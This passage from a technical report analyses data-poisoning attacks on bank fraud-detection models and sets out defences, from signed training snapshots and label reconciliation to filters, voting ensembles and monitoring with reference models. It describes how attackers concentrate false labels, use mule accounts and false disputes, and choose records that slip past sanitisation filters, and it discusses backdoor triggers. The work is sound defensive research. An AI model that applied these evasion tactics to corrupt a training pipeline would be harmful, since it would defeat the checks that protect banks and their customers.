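False positives rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the system. The example bank wrongly flags 4,000 genuine payments every two weeks, so this would mean about 530 to 3,300 more in the same period. The higher figure would add heavily to the workload of analysts who already see five genuine payments for every two frauds. XGBoost seems to offer the best trade-off, since it needed the smallest proportion of artificial frauds and lost almost nothing to attackers with limited knowledge.

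Two existing defences did much worse. Filters that remove outliers from the training data did not help consistently, as expected when the false records imitate the victims' own habits. Adversarial training, which comes from image recognition and trains a model on slightly distorted examples, could be used only on the neural network. It changed average losses by −6% to +13%, while the artificial frauds cut the same network's losses by 35% to 65%.

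This comparison favours the new defence, because the same team designed both the attack and the artificial frauds. Their attacker chose amounts and times carefully but filled in most other details at random, and the defence teaches the model to distrust random changes in those details. A thief who works through the victim's own device would share her connection and leave fewer such clues. Paladini and colleagues name attackers who adapt to the defence as a subject for future work. In *AttaXBench*, a later Milan thesis, Gesmundo found that defences only partly reduced the damage in more realistic scenarios.

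### Complaints, retraining and chance

The experiment assumes that the bank protects a victim only if its system flags a fraud. It also assumes that customers never complain, so no false label is corrected. It is hard to believe that none of thirty customers would complain about losing sums like these over two months. In the 2022 measurements on payment cards, the holders or the bank blocked a large majority of defrauded cards within ten days. If fraudulent bank transfers were discovered as quickly, most frauds from the start of a two-week period would be labelled correctly by the next update, and only the most recent would enter the training set as genuine.

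Whether those last few do lasting harm depends on how the bank stores its labels. If the bank looks up every label again at each update, a late complaint corrects the record, and the wrong label affects the model for only one cycle. If it copies each label once and never checks it again, the model keeps training on the wrong label.

A second problem is that the losses have three possible causes. The attacker may have been good at evasion. His accepted payments altered the victims' histories straight away, and retraining then altered the model. Paladini and colleagues report results only for systems that retrained throughout, so nobody can tell from their figures how much retraining contributed. The weekly growth in takings does not prove that retraining helped him, because the attacker was programmed to ask for more each time.

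Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference overall between the two update schedules, even though one retrained the system twice as often. This is a rough clue that retraining on false labels was not the main cause, since more frequent retraining might then have led to greater losses. The exception was the neural network, which lost almost twice as much with weekly updates when it faced an attacker with full knowledge.

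A related thesis from 2021–22, Ventura's *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, found a much larger gap. It simulated attacks on eight systems and 15 victims. An attacker with full knowledge stole roughly four to six times as much from the Italian victims when the bank retrained weekly. But the attacker also launched a new round after every update, so weekly retraining allowed twice as many rounds in which to increase the thefts, and this alone could explain the gap. The simulation also seems not to have limited thefts to what victims had in their accounts. The highest total was €11.3 million in eight weeks, or about €750,000 per victim, and most real accounts would have been emptied long before that.

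The design of the Milan systems is another reason to doubt that retraining accounted for most of the attack's effect. XGBoost used 32 trees, each at most two splits deep, so each sorted the payments into no more than four leaves. With some 300,000 payments in the training set before the attack, a leaf held about 75,000 on average. A hundred false records would barely change the score of such a leaf, although they could matter in a much smaller one that contained mostly frauds.

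A bank could measure the effect of poisoning on its own model by replaying the same attack twice and comparing the losses. In one replay it would retrain the model on the false labels, and in the other it would correct the labels before each update but leave the customers' histories unchanged. Freezing the model would be a poorer control, because a frozen model also does not adapt to ordinary drift.

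Chance also strongly affects the results, since each averages only three runs with thirty victims. One of the outlier filters raised the random forest's average loss by 46% at the lowest level of knowledge and cut it by 32% at the middle level. Paladini and colleagues attribute such swings to the choice of victims. The 31.89% increase for active learning is within the same range and may be due to chance. The near-total protection of XGBoost is too large and too consistent to dismiss as chance.

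### Could outsiders inject enough payments?

Lunghi and colleagues have doubts about poisoning because they think even many fraudsters working in parallel could hardly outweigh the volume of data. Later in the paper they soften this view, because systems adapt to drift and the most recent data can therefore have a disproportionate influence on the model. This may partly solve the attacker's problem of scale.

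Under the Milan weighting formula, a four-month-old payment counts for about half as much as a new one. The dataset spans about four months, so recency at most doubled the influence of the false records. A bank that trained only on the past two weeks would give them much more influence.

The main disagreement is about what the false records have to outnumber. The example bank processes nearly 19 times as many payments as the Milan dataset contains for the same length of time. If the false records' share of all payments were decisive, a thief with limited knowledge would need to get about 1,000 to 2,100 frauds accepted at the bank in two months, instead of 55 to 114. On this assumption Lunghi and colleagues are right, because the bank misses about 1,600 frauds from all thieves combined in eight weeks, and a single gang would have to get at least as many accepted as everyone else.

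But a thief only needs the model to accept one kind of payment, so his mislabelled frauds have to outnumber only the correctly labelled frauds of that kind. If that group is small, a few dozen records might be enough at a bank of any size. The Milan results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because they don't isolate the effect of retraining.

The attack also requires resources that many fraudsters lack. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, point out that putting malware on a customer's device and studying her past payments is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, which limits how many people can mount such attacks and how often. Card systems may also use features based on the shop's payment terminal, which the thief would have to control as well. Earlier research suggests that most card thieves do not consider the cardholder's habits before committing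 their first fraud.

The same paper describes retraining as a risk for the thief, because a pattern that worked yesterday may fail after an update. This assumes that complaints have corrected the labels on his earlier frauds by the time the model is retrained. The loop assumes that those frauds enter the training set as genuine, in which case the update helps him. A bank can find out which applies by counting how many of its accepted frauds were still labelled "genuine" when it last retrained.

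### Disputes and clean histories

Outsiders can also influence labels by telling the bank something untrue. When a customer disputes a payment she really made, the bank may record it as fraud. Most people who do this presumably just want their money back. Because they don't intend to mislead the next model, their disputes are not data poisoning as defined here, but they still add wrong labels.

An organised group could use the same method on purpose, for instance to harm a competitor. Suppose a shop receives 300 payments from the example bank's customers in two weeks, of which three are fraudulent. If 30 customers falsely dispute their purchases, the shop's recorded fraud rate rises from 1% to 11%, and the next model may start blocking the shop's honest customers. At a bank that gives frauds extra weight in training, each false dispute would have a larger effect.

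False disputes leave evidence. Each has a named customer, and the shop may hold proof of delivery. The bank can store "the customer disputes this" and "we have confirmed fraud" as separate facts and train only on the second, though it then waits longer for labels. The bank also needs to record when a dispute was rejected, because a goodwill refund is weak evidence about whether fraud occurred.

A thief who wants the bank to label his payment "genuine" has to prevent the bank's questions or answer them. If he controls the customer's phone, he can reply "yes, this was me" when the bank asks her to confirm a payment. The bank then labels a payment it had found suspicious as genuine, because the customer appears to have confirmed it. Such a reply deserves less trust when the phone number or device has changed recently.

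Criminals can also open accounts, or take over dormant ones, and use them for ordinary payments for months. This gives each account a clean history, and it could also affect the model's training. If a group sends money between its own accounts, the owners have authorised the payments, so nobody complains and the label "genuine" is correct. A review of the labels would find nothing wrong, even though the group chose the payments to teach the model that a certain pattern is harmless.

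This weakens the argument from cost. Lunghi and colleagues consider thieves with a limited number of stolen cards, which banks block one by one, whereas someone who moves his own money loses little except fees and time. But his practice payments come from accounts with their own histories, and a later payment from a victim's account may look quite different to the model. Paladini and colleagues did not test this route, and its effect would depend heavily on which features the bank's model uses. To look for it, a bank should examine groups of accounts that share devices or recipients, because each payment would look fine on its own.

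### The public record of incidents

Outsiders corrupt the data that automated systems learn from. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) describes spam filters as a classic target, because operators retrain them on mail that an adversary partly controls. A bank that retrains on accepted payments is in much the same position. Online platforms face a cruder version every day. According to Help Net Security's article on the F-Secure experiment, many online services sell likes, followers and reviews to buyers with no technical skill, and these purchases can corrupt the platforms' models.

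Much of the evidence on malware classifiers comes from experiments. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reviews several. In one, poisoned samples making up 5% of the data caused a program that sorted malware into 40 families to merge them all into one. In another, researchers planted a backdoor that made a detector treat certain malware as harmless but still catch the rest.

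MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes both real incidents and demonstrations by researchers, so not every case in it is a crime. Its poisoning cases include the chatbot Tay and a batch of altered ransomware samples that someone uploaded to a platform where security firms share malware. The ransomware case resembles the bank's problem with purchased fraud lists, because the contamination reached a source that many organisations learn from.

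Claims about fraud models are much weaker. Kovačević, Radenković and Nikolić (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in banking sector*, state that attackers manipulated a financial institution's training data until its system approved fraudulent transactions. They give no name, date or amount. The same sentence appears twice, the second time directly after a scenario they call hypothetical. It may refer to a real event, but readers cannot check it.

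A blog post, *Understanding Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures for Machine Learning*, claims that Microsoft discovered in March 2024 that attackers had injected 340,000 false records into a fraud detection system over six months, reducing its accuracy from 94% to 67% and letting through $12 million in fraud. The story has no traceable primary source, and the numbers are implausible. At 67% accuracy, the example bank would misjudge 330,000 payments every two weeks. Only 2,000 of its payments in that time are fraudulent, so at least 328,000 of the errors would be legitimate payments that the bank had stopped, and customers would complain within hours.

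The same post attributes to IBM a finding that poisoning affects 23% of machine-learning systems in use each year. That figure is also untraced, and a reliable one would be hard to get from any survey, because firms can report only the attacks they notice and targeted attacks are meant to go unnoticed. Respondents may also count accidental labelling errors or failed attempts. Before using such a percentage, a bank should find out who answered, what they counted as poisoning, and how they established that it was deliberate.

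Surveys of research can also make experiments look like real incidents. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) illustrates the danger to fraud detection with the insurance-fraud experiment, a laboratory test in which poisoning nearly halved recall, and adds that flipping 5% of the labels was enough. At the example bank, flipping 5% would mean changing 50,000 labels.

None of these sources confirms that a fraud model was poisoned. Confirmation would require a named institution, the corrupted records, and a comparison showing that a model trained without them catches the frauds that the live model missed. Few banks would have a reason to publish this, and many may never have looked. A successful Milan-style attack would appear in the accounts as a few dozen missed frauds, and an investigator who recovered the money and closed the cases would have little reason to check what the next model had learned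 from them.

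## Checking the training data before each update

The example bank trains a new model every two weeks and has one chance to catch corrupted records before each training run. The early checks show definitively whether anyone has altered a record since the bank stored it. The later checks only estimate which records are wrong, so they miss some false labels and discard some correct ones.

Official guidance covers the early checks best. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* (2025) with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure to review that guidance. The guidance is general and sets no thresholds for fraud data, so a bank has to work those out itself.

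### Who may write, and what the bank keeps

Analysts need to record verdicts in the fraud case system, but they don't need write access to the training data. The example bank could give that access only to one automated process that copies the verdicts across, and require a colleague to review any code change an engineer makes to that process. A dishonest analyst could then falsify the verdicts on her own cases but not on those her colleagues had closed.

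The NSA, CISA, FBI and partners recommend an append-only ledger, where people correct an entry by adding a new one and signing it. If someone changes a payment's label from "fraud" to "genuine", the ledger keeps both labels, each with a name and a date.

Before each update, the bank saves a snapshot of the training set and computes a cryptographic hash of it, a checksum that changes if anyone alters even one label. The bank signs the hash and stores it with the version of the code that assembled the data. The training software recomputes the hash before it starts. If the database fails this kind of check, the guidance tells organisations to abort training and audit the whole database.

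An insider could also make a change just before the freeze. The guidance describes the same weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots twice a month. Someone can add false text to a page shortly before a snapshot, so that the snapshot captures it before other editors remove it. One remedy is to freeze edits long enough for review. A bank could likewise hold back labels changed in the last day or two until someone has looked at them.

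These controls protect a label only after someone has entered it. A false verdict still gets a valid signature, and an intruder who has taken over an employee's account may also be able to sign.

### Comparing labels with the case system

Suppose someone gets past the controls and changes 60 of the example bank's 2,000 fraud labels to "genuine" in the training set. The recorded number of frauds falls to 1,940. The standard deviation is about 45 (√2,000), so the drop is 60/45 = 1.3 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a total this low in about one period in eleven. An alarm set at three standard deviations would not go off until about 135 labels had been changed.

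A row-by-row comparison does not depend on chance. The bank takes the 2,000 payments that the case system lists as fraud, looks up each one in the snapshot by payment number, and compares the labels. The labels agree for 1,940 payments and do not agree for 60. The same search finds frauds missing from the snapshot, for example because an engineer changed the query to drop them. A second comparison, from the snapshot to the case system, finds genuine payments that someone has relabelled as fraud.

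In practice the list would be longer than 60, because complaints keep arriving after the freeze. A late complaint produces the same mismatch as tampering, with "genuine" in the snapshot and "fraud" in the case system. The bank therefore has to compare the snapshot with the case system as it stood at the freeze, which it can do only if the case system dates every verdict.

The comparison misses every label that was also wrong in the case system. If an analyst closed a fraud as legitimate, or the customer never complained, both systems hold the same false label. The comparison would find nothing after an attack like the one simulated in Milan.

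To find false verdicts, the bank can have a second analyst re-examine a random sample of the alerts closed as genuine. Suppose the 60 labels had been false in the case system from the start, and all came from the alert queue. The queue would then contain 4,060 alerts closed as genuine. A sample of 100 would have a 78% chance of including at least one false verdict, and a sample of 300 would have a 99% chance, but the second analyst would still have to recognise that the verdict was false.

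### Looking for shifts within segments

Changes too small to notice in the bank's total can stand out in a segment of the data, such as one payment type. If all 60 false labels belonged to a segment that normally has 150 frauds per period, its count would fall to 90. The standard deviation for that segment is about 12, so the fall is nearly five standard deviations.

Counting frauds by segment makes an attack harder to hide, because the attacker has to concentrate her false labels to change a decision. But it does not catch the smallest attacks. In the leaf with 120 frauds and 80 genuine payments, relabelling 21 frauds as genuine was enough to change the decision. Even if the bank happened to count frauds in exactly that group, the count would fall by only 1.9 standard deviations. Smaller segments also mean more false alarms. With 100 segments and an alarm at three standard deviations, chance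 alone would trigger a false alarm roughly every four updates.

The bank can run similar tests on the fields themselves, comparing their ranges, averages and category frequencies with those of earlier periods. But these tests would catch only the cruder backdoor triggers.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Where no independent record of a label exists, the bank can only judge whether the label is plausible. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes an algorithm that compares each record with its k nearest neighbours, the k records whose fields are most similar. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a chosen threshold of at least one half, the algorithm gives the record that label. The method assumes that similar records have the same label and that its mistakes fall about equally on both classes.

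One test of relabelling used a linear classifier with 100 training records from each of three datasets, on breast tumours, handwritten digits and spam. Flipping the most damaging 20% of the labels raised the error to between 2.8 and 6 times its level without poisoning. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on two datasets and slightly above it on the third.

The two classes in those datasets were similar in size. At the example bank, only 29% of flagged payments are fraud. If a fraud's ten neighbours have that mix, about three are frauds and seven are genuine payments, so the algorithm would relabel it as genuine.

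Once an attack has succeeded, the filter can add more false labels. After 21 relabellings, the leaf holds 99 records labelled "fraud" and 101 labelled "genuine". If the algorithm compared each record with all the others in the leaf, it would keep the 21 false labels and change the remaining 99 frauds to "genuine". A bank should therefore send suspicious labels to an analyst rather than let the algorithm change them.

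How well a check works also depends on how the bank measures similarity. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested several checks on 50,000 small photographs after changing 3% of the labels to plant a backdoor. They scored each check by the probability that it ranks a random false label as more suspicious than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In an attack that made dogs carrying the trigger pass as cats, a nearest-neighbour check scored 0.546 when it measured similarity with a model trained on the corrupted labels, which had learned to place the mislabelled dogs near the cats. The same check scored 0.967 when it used a network that had never seen the labels. A network pretrained on payment histories might help a bank in the same way, but the experiment used only images.

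Dey and Islam then retrained the model after each clean-up and found that better detection did not always make the model safer. One method scored higher than their preferred check on two of four attacks, but in the attack on dogs and cats it left the backdoor 2.6 times as successful as their check did. Another method removed a backdoor but deleted 20% of every class, which at the example bank would be 200,000 payments, including 400 frauds. Their preferred check deleted only 6% of the data in that case. On the three harder attacks, it left the backdoor about a quarter as successful as before.

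### Removing outliers with a trusted set

A trusted set is a fixed collection of payments whose labels staff have checked by hand and that the bank keeps out of reach of the normal data pipeline. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) used such a set to define normal records. They split the trusted records by label and measured how far each one lay from its nearest neighbours. For each label, they set a distance limit that covered 99% of the trusted records, and dropped any new record beyond it. This method assumes that the trusted set is clean and that poisoned records lie far from genuine ones with the same label.

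The table gives the share of test records that the model got wrong when the number of poisoned records equalled 20% of the training set.

| Data and attack | Clean data | Poisoned, no filter | Poisoned, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, inserted records | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Handwritten digits, inserted records | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| Spam, random label flips | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |

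The inserted records were designed for maximum damage and lay far from the other records, so the filter caught most of them. The flipped labels belonged to real emails, and the filter undid less than half of the harm they caused. At the example bank, the same limit would also remove about 10,000 correctly labelled payments at every update, including 20 frauds.

The trusted set may also need to be very large. *SAGE* (2026) describes a defence that by default treats 20% of the training data as trusted. The defence's accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%. For the example bank, 20% would be 200,000 hand-checked payments. Even 0.5% would be 5,000, and only about ten of those would be frauds if staff chose them at random. The bank would do better to pick several hundred confirmed frauds deliberately.

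An attacker who expects a filter can choose records that pass it. The Milan attacker's records imitated his victims' habits and did so without special effort. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24%, despite filters based on distance, nearest neighbours and training error.

Some poisoned records cluster near the average of a class instead of standing out as outliers. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) studied one such attack in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*. They flagged records that were unusually close to their neighbours, and achieved perfect scores on two image datasets. But the rule is tailored to this attack. At a bank, it would also flag the thousands of legitimate payments that are almost identical, such as those for monthly travel passes.

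A false record can be an exact copy of a real one except for its label. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested two pretrained models that infer answers from labelled example rows. Adding one copy of a row with the wrong label changed the prediction for that row in 53% of cases for one model and 65% for the other, and adding three copies changed almost all of them. Most of the few rows whose predictions stayed the same even after five copies already had a correctly labelled duplicate among the examples. A bank could therefore search for identical payments with opposite labels, but it would miss a false copy if the data contained no correctly labelled duplicate.

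### Testing a batch by its effect

The bank can also measure how new records affect the model. It trains one model with the new batch and one without it, tests both on the trusted set, and rejects the batch if the model trained on it performs worse. Researchers first applied this method to single records in spam filtering. Paudice and colleagues point out in their study of outliers that testing each record requires retraining the model every time, which would mean a million training runs for the example bank. Testing a whole batch takes two runs, but it does not show which records are at fault.

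The method assumes that the damage will show up in the model's results on the trusted set, which is reasonable when poisoning makes the model worse overall. In the insurance-fraud experiment in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, poisoning cut the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.83 to 0.42 for fraudulent claims and from 0.98 to 0.85 for honest ones. A bank should therefore measure the model's performance on fraud cases separately.

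Some models lose little accuracy even when many of their training labels are false, so an accuracy test can miss the corruption. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of the labels on handwritten digits reduced a logistic regression's accuracy by about seven percentage points and a random forest's by less than one. A bank that uses tree-based models could also run the batch test on a logistic regression, because widespread false labels reduce its accuracy more.

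A check against a trusted set can miss targeted poisoning. If the poisoning affects only the leaf with 120 of the example bank's 2,000 frauds, a trusted set with ten frauds will contain an average of 0.6 from that leaf, and one with 500 will contain about 30. A larger trusted set does not help against a backdoor, because none of its payments carries the trigger.

### Trimmed training

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) presents TRIM, a method that builds the filter into training. TRIM first fits a model to a random selection of the records, as many as the user believes to be clean. It then selects the same number of records from the whole set, choosing those with the smallest errors, fits a new model to them, and repeats the process until the selection stops changing. TRIM assumes that poisoned records fit the pattern in the clean records badly, and that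 the user can estimate in advance how many records are poisoned.

On data about health care, loans and property, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the error of a model trained on clean data. Testing records by their effect gave errors up to 71 times as large. But the models were linear regressions that predicted a number, such as a drug dose, and the attacks were meant only to make predictions worse overall.

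Trimming is a particular problem for fraud data because correctly labelled frauds that the model misses have some of the largest errors. The example bank has 400 of them. If it trimmed the 1% of its records with the largest errors, or 10,000 payments, it could lose all 400, and the next model would be even more likely to miss such frauds. Trimming separately within each class would limit this loss, but it would not stop an attacker who finds harmful records that fit the model well, as in the 2018 attacks on spam detection.

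### Voting among models trained on separate data

The agencies' guidance also recommends combining several models, since poisoned records may affect only some of them. Combining models gives little protection in an ordinary random forest, because each record usually appears in about 63% of the trees. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, instead put each record into only one of k parts, trained one model on each part and combined the models' predictions by vote. Adding or removing a record can then change at most one vote.

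This gives a guarantee that does not depend on what the poisoned records look like. The number of added or removed records that cannot change a decision is half the winning margin, rounded down (with a small correction for how the system breaks ties). If 51 models vote 40 to 11 to block a payment, then

(40 − 11) / 2 = 14.5, so 14 records cannot change the result.

In the worst case, 14 records turn 14 votes and the payment is still blocked by 26 to 25.

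The number of relabelled records the guarantee covers depends on how the bank assigns records to parts. If the assignment depends on the label, relabelling a payment can move it from one part to another and affect two votes, so the guarantee covers only seven relabelled records. If it depends only on the payment number, the guarantee covers 14. Neither guarantee would cover the 60 changed labels, which could affect all 51 models.

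The guarantee differs for each payment and is very weak when the vote is close. A vote of 27 to 24, for example, tolerates only one corrupted record. A single accepted fraud can also affect several parts, because it alters the features of the customer's later payments, which may belong to other parts. The bank could keep all of a customer's payments in one part, but features based on the recipient's history would still draw on payments in other parts.

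Splitting the data makes each model less accurate because it has fewer records to learn from. With 51 parts, each model would learn from about 19,600 payments and only 39 frauds. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) gives a rule of thumb for the number of models the data can support, which is the size of the dataset divided by the number of records one model needs. If the example bank needed 500 frauds to train an acceptable model, it could have only four parts, and even a unanimous vote would tolerate at most two corrupted records.

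*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each record, in a controlled way, to train several models. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that such voting schemes are within a constant factor of the best any defence can achieve. If so, a bank with few fraud examples cannot expect much more protection from a more sophisticated scheme.

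The published results vary with the difficulty of the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted records on handwritten digits, but only nine on a harder set of photographs. The guarantee for the photographs rose to more than 300 changes when the attacker could change only labels. In that version, every model learned from all the images without labels, and only the labels were divided among the models. A bank with a network pretrained on payment histories could try something similar by giving each copy of the network a separate share of the fraud labels. Ant International's pretrained network performed well with only 76 labelled frauds, though 39 is about half that. The guarantee would also assume that nobody had corrupted the payment histories.

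Training several models doesn't have to take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi made each model smaller as they used more of them, and trained 16 small models in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. Predictions took about six times as long, which could be a problem for a firm that has to decide within 250 milliseconds.

They also mention a variant that divides the data by time, which may suit a bank better. Thirteen models, each trained on a different two-week period, would have about 2,000 frauds each instead of 39. If the models voted 10 to 3, an attacker could corrupt every record in any three periods without changing the result. However, the oldest models would be half a year out of date, and a patient attacker could spread the corruption over more periods.

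### Approving the training run

After the automatic checks, a second person decides whether training may start. She should not have permission to change labels or the training code, and she should not have assembled the data. She receives the signed hash, the list of mismatches with an explanation for each, the fraud counts by segment, the number of frauds and genuine payments that the filters removed, and the results of the batch test. If the bank trains on artificial frauds, she also needs a separate list of them, because they have no counterpart in the case system.

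If 60 labels disagree with the case system and nobody can explain why, she refuses to approve the update. The bank keeps its current model while someone investigates. That model gradually becomes less accurate as fraud changes, but a delay of a few days should usually do little harm. The pressure to approve anyway will be greatest during a wave of new fraud, when the bank most wants an updated model and analysts have had the least time to check the labels.

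The reviewer can also start approving every snapshot out of habit. The bank can test for this by changing a few labels in a copy of the snapshot, sending the copy through the checks, and seeing whether she refuses to approve it.

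## Noticing a corrupted model in use and telling corruption from ordinary change

Some corrupted records will get past the checks before training, so the bank also has to monitor the finished model's behaviour. When monitoring raises an alert, the bank has to find out whether someone corrupted the training data or fraud itself has changed.

### A loss in one segment

Suppose one segment of the example bank's business has 2,280 payments every two weeks, of which 100 are fraud. After an update, the model misses 40 more frauds than before, all in this segment, and flags half as many genuine payments there.

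| Segment results over two weeks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 60 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 200 | 100 |
| All payments flagged | 280 | 140 |

Across the whole bank, the model now catches 1,560 of 2,000 frauds, so recall falls from 80% to 78%. If the model has an 80% chance of catching each fraud, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the number caught is √(2,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 18. The fall of 40 frauds is about 2.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a fall that large about once in 80 periods, or three years, but recall also moves whenever fraudsters change their habits, so a busy fraud team would probably not investigate.

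In the segment, recall falls from 80% to 40%, so the model misses 40 more of the 100 frauds there. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 frauds, so those 40 are a drop of 10 standard deviations, which chance can't explain.

These figures slightly overstate how well the method works. Frauds by one gang tend to succeed or fail together, so real results vary more than the formula predicts. The bank should use its own past data to measure how much each segment's results usually vary from period to period.

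### How soon each signal arrives

| Signal | First useful reading | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the reference model | Hours to days | Corruption older than the reference model, or in customers' histories |
| Results on the trusted set | Before launch, then daily | Frauds and triggers missing from the set |
| Complaints about accepted payments | One to ten days | Frauds that nobody reports |
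| Recall by segment | About ten days, longer for chargebacks | Frauds that nobody reports |
| Random review of accepted payments | When analysts finish | Losses too rare for the sample |

A reference model is an older model that the bank keeps unchanged and runs beside the live one. Both score every payment, but only the live model's score affects how the payment is handled. If the reference model still behaves as the live one did before the update, the two will disagree on about ten payments a day in the damaged segment. The bank can detect this disagreement without fraud labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) mentions that the payment firm Adyen runs "ghost" models in the background to detect divergence.

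A reference model trained on last month's data may have learned the same false labels as the live model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* makes the general point that models trained on the same biased data continue to agree. The bank should therefore keep several reference models of different ages. The older ones are more likely to be clean, but they also disagree with the live model more often for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

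Both models also use the same customer histories, and a thief's accepted payments alter those histories. Comparing the models therefore shows only the damage that came through retraining.

A backdoor causes no disagreement between the model in use and a clean reference model until someone uses the trigger. Comparing the two should then reveal the backdoor from the first triggered payments, because the reference model never learned the trigger. In a network-traffic experiment by Nassiri and colleagues, the clean XGBoost model was unaffected by the trigger that fooled the poisoned models, though the experiment did not test monitoring.

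The bank can test a new model on the trusted set as soon as the model is trained. If the set holds 500 frauds in the usual proportions, 25 come from the damaged segment, and the new model catches 10 of them instead of 20. Total recall on the set falls by only two points, but the bank can list the frauds that the old model caught and the new one misses. Ten missed frauds from one segment would stand out on that list. The bank can also run the set through the live system every day. The model doesn't change between updates, so its scores on these payments should stay the same.

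Complaints start within a day. After a week, the model has missed about 30 frauds in the damaged segment instead of the usual 10. If customers have reported half of them, the bank has 15 complaints instead of 5. Complaints also rise when there is more fraud, so the bank also has to check how many frauds it caught. If fraud in the segment had tripled and the model worked as before, the number caught would have tripled too, but here it halves.

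Recall takes longest to measure, and early estimates are too high because analysts confirm flagged frauds quickly while missed ones wait for a complaint. In the 2022 card measurements, 30% of defrauded cards were blocked within a day. At that rate, one day after each payment the bank would know of 40 caught and 18 missed frauds in the damaged segment, giving an apparent recall of 69%. The bank needs to compare this with the normal figure at the same age, 93% (80 caught and 6 missed), because 69% could look acceptable on its own. *Evidence Sufficiency* describes this use of early labels and warns that it fails if customers begin to report fraud faster or more slowly.

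### The cost of watching many segments

The example bank doesn't know in advance which segment to watch. If it sets an alarm at three standard deviations for recall in each of 100 segments, it gets a false alarm roughly every four periods, as with the fraud counts before training. If each segment has only 20 frauds, recall has to fall from 80% to 50% before the alarm sounds. A given percentage fall is easier to detect in larger segments, but these are more likely to include unaffected payments, which make the measured fall smaller.

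Checking a model every day with an ordinary statistical test raises the risk of a false alarm, because the test is designed for a single check at a time fixed in advance. *Evidence Sufficiency* recommends sequential tests, which stay valid however often the bank checks, though its own experiments used fixed thresholds.

A simple sequential test for the example bank works like a series of fair bets. Each segment starts with a score of 1. The bank halves the score for every fraud the model catches and triples it for every fraud the model misses. If recall is still 80%, the expected change is

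0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 10,000 to one in 10,000. Over 100 segments, the chance of even one false alarm is at most 1%.

If recall has fallen to 40%, the score grows by a typical factor of 0.5^0.4 × 3^0.6 = 1.47 per fraud and passes 10,000 after about 24 frauds. The damaged segment has 100 frauds in two weeks, so the bank needs three or four days of labelled payments instead of the full two weeks. It must enter the frauds in order of payment, after a fixed wait for complaints, because otherwise the caught frauds are entered first and keep the score low.

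### Reviewing accepted payments

Some customers never complain, so analysts also need to check payments that the model accepted. A purely random sample of these finds very little fraud. The example bank accepts 994,400 payments, of which 400 are fraud, so a sample of 5,000 contains about two frauds on average and none about 13% of the time. After the bad update, the average rises from 2.0 to 2.2. Even a perfect review of every accepted payment would find 440 frauds instead of 400, a difference of only two standard deviations.

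A sample with no fraud is also weak reassurance. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* gives a formula for how many fraud-free reviews are needed to support a given limit on the fraud rate. In the formula's simplest form, the example bank would need nearly 3,000 such reviews (the n at which 0.999^n falls to 0.05) to conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of its accepted payments are fraud, a limit two and a half times the bank's normal rate.

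The same paper simulated random audits on public fraud data, where the model could approve payments alone only if audits had shown the risk to be low enough. On one set of online payments, auditing 10% of payments led to the least total work, with people reviewing 23.2% of all payments. Auditing 5% left too little evidence, so more payments went to analysts and the total rose to 27.0%. Auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. At the example bank, auditing 10% of accepted payments would mean about 99,000 reviews every two weeks, nearly 18 times its current number of alerts.

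The bank should therefore direct most of its reviews to the payments where missed fraud is most likely. In the damaged segment, 500 reviews of accepted payments would find about 14 frauds instead of the usual 5. Reviewing the payments that only the reference model flags would be more efficient still. These 140 payments include all 40 of the newly missed frauds, so reviewing 35 of them at random would find about ten.

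Some reviews still have to be random, because an attacker may choose a segment that nobody considers risky. The bank can give every accepted payment at least a small chance of review, and risky ones a larger chance. To estimate the total number of missed frauds, it weights each fraud it finds by the inverse of that payment's chance of selection. Reviewers will still miss some frauds that imitate the customer's habits, unless they ask the customer.

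*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* proves that old labels, together with the fields and scores of recent payments, are not enough to establish how much fraud the model is accepting now. The same data could be observed whether all the unlabelled payments were genuine or all were fraud. To estimate that amount, the bank has to label some recent payments or assume a limit on how quickly fraud can change.

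### What drift monitors detect

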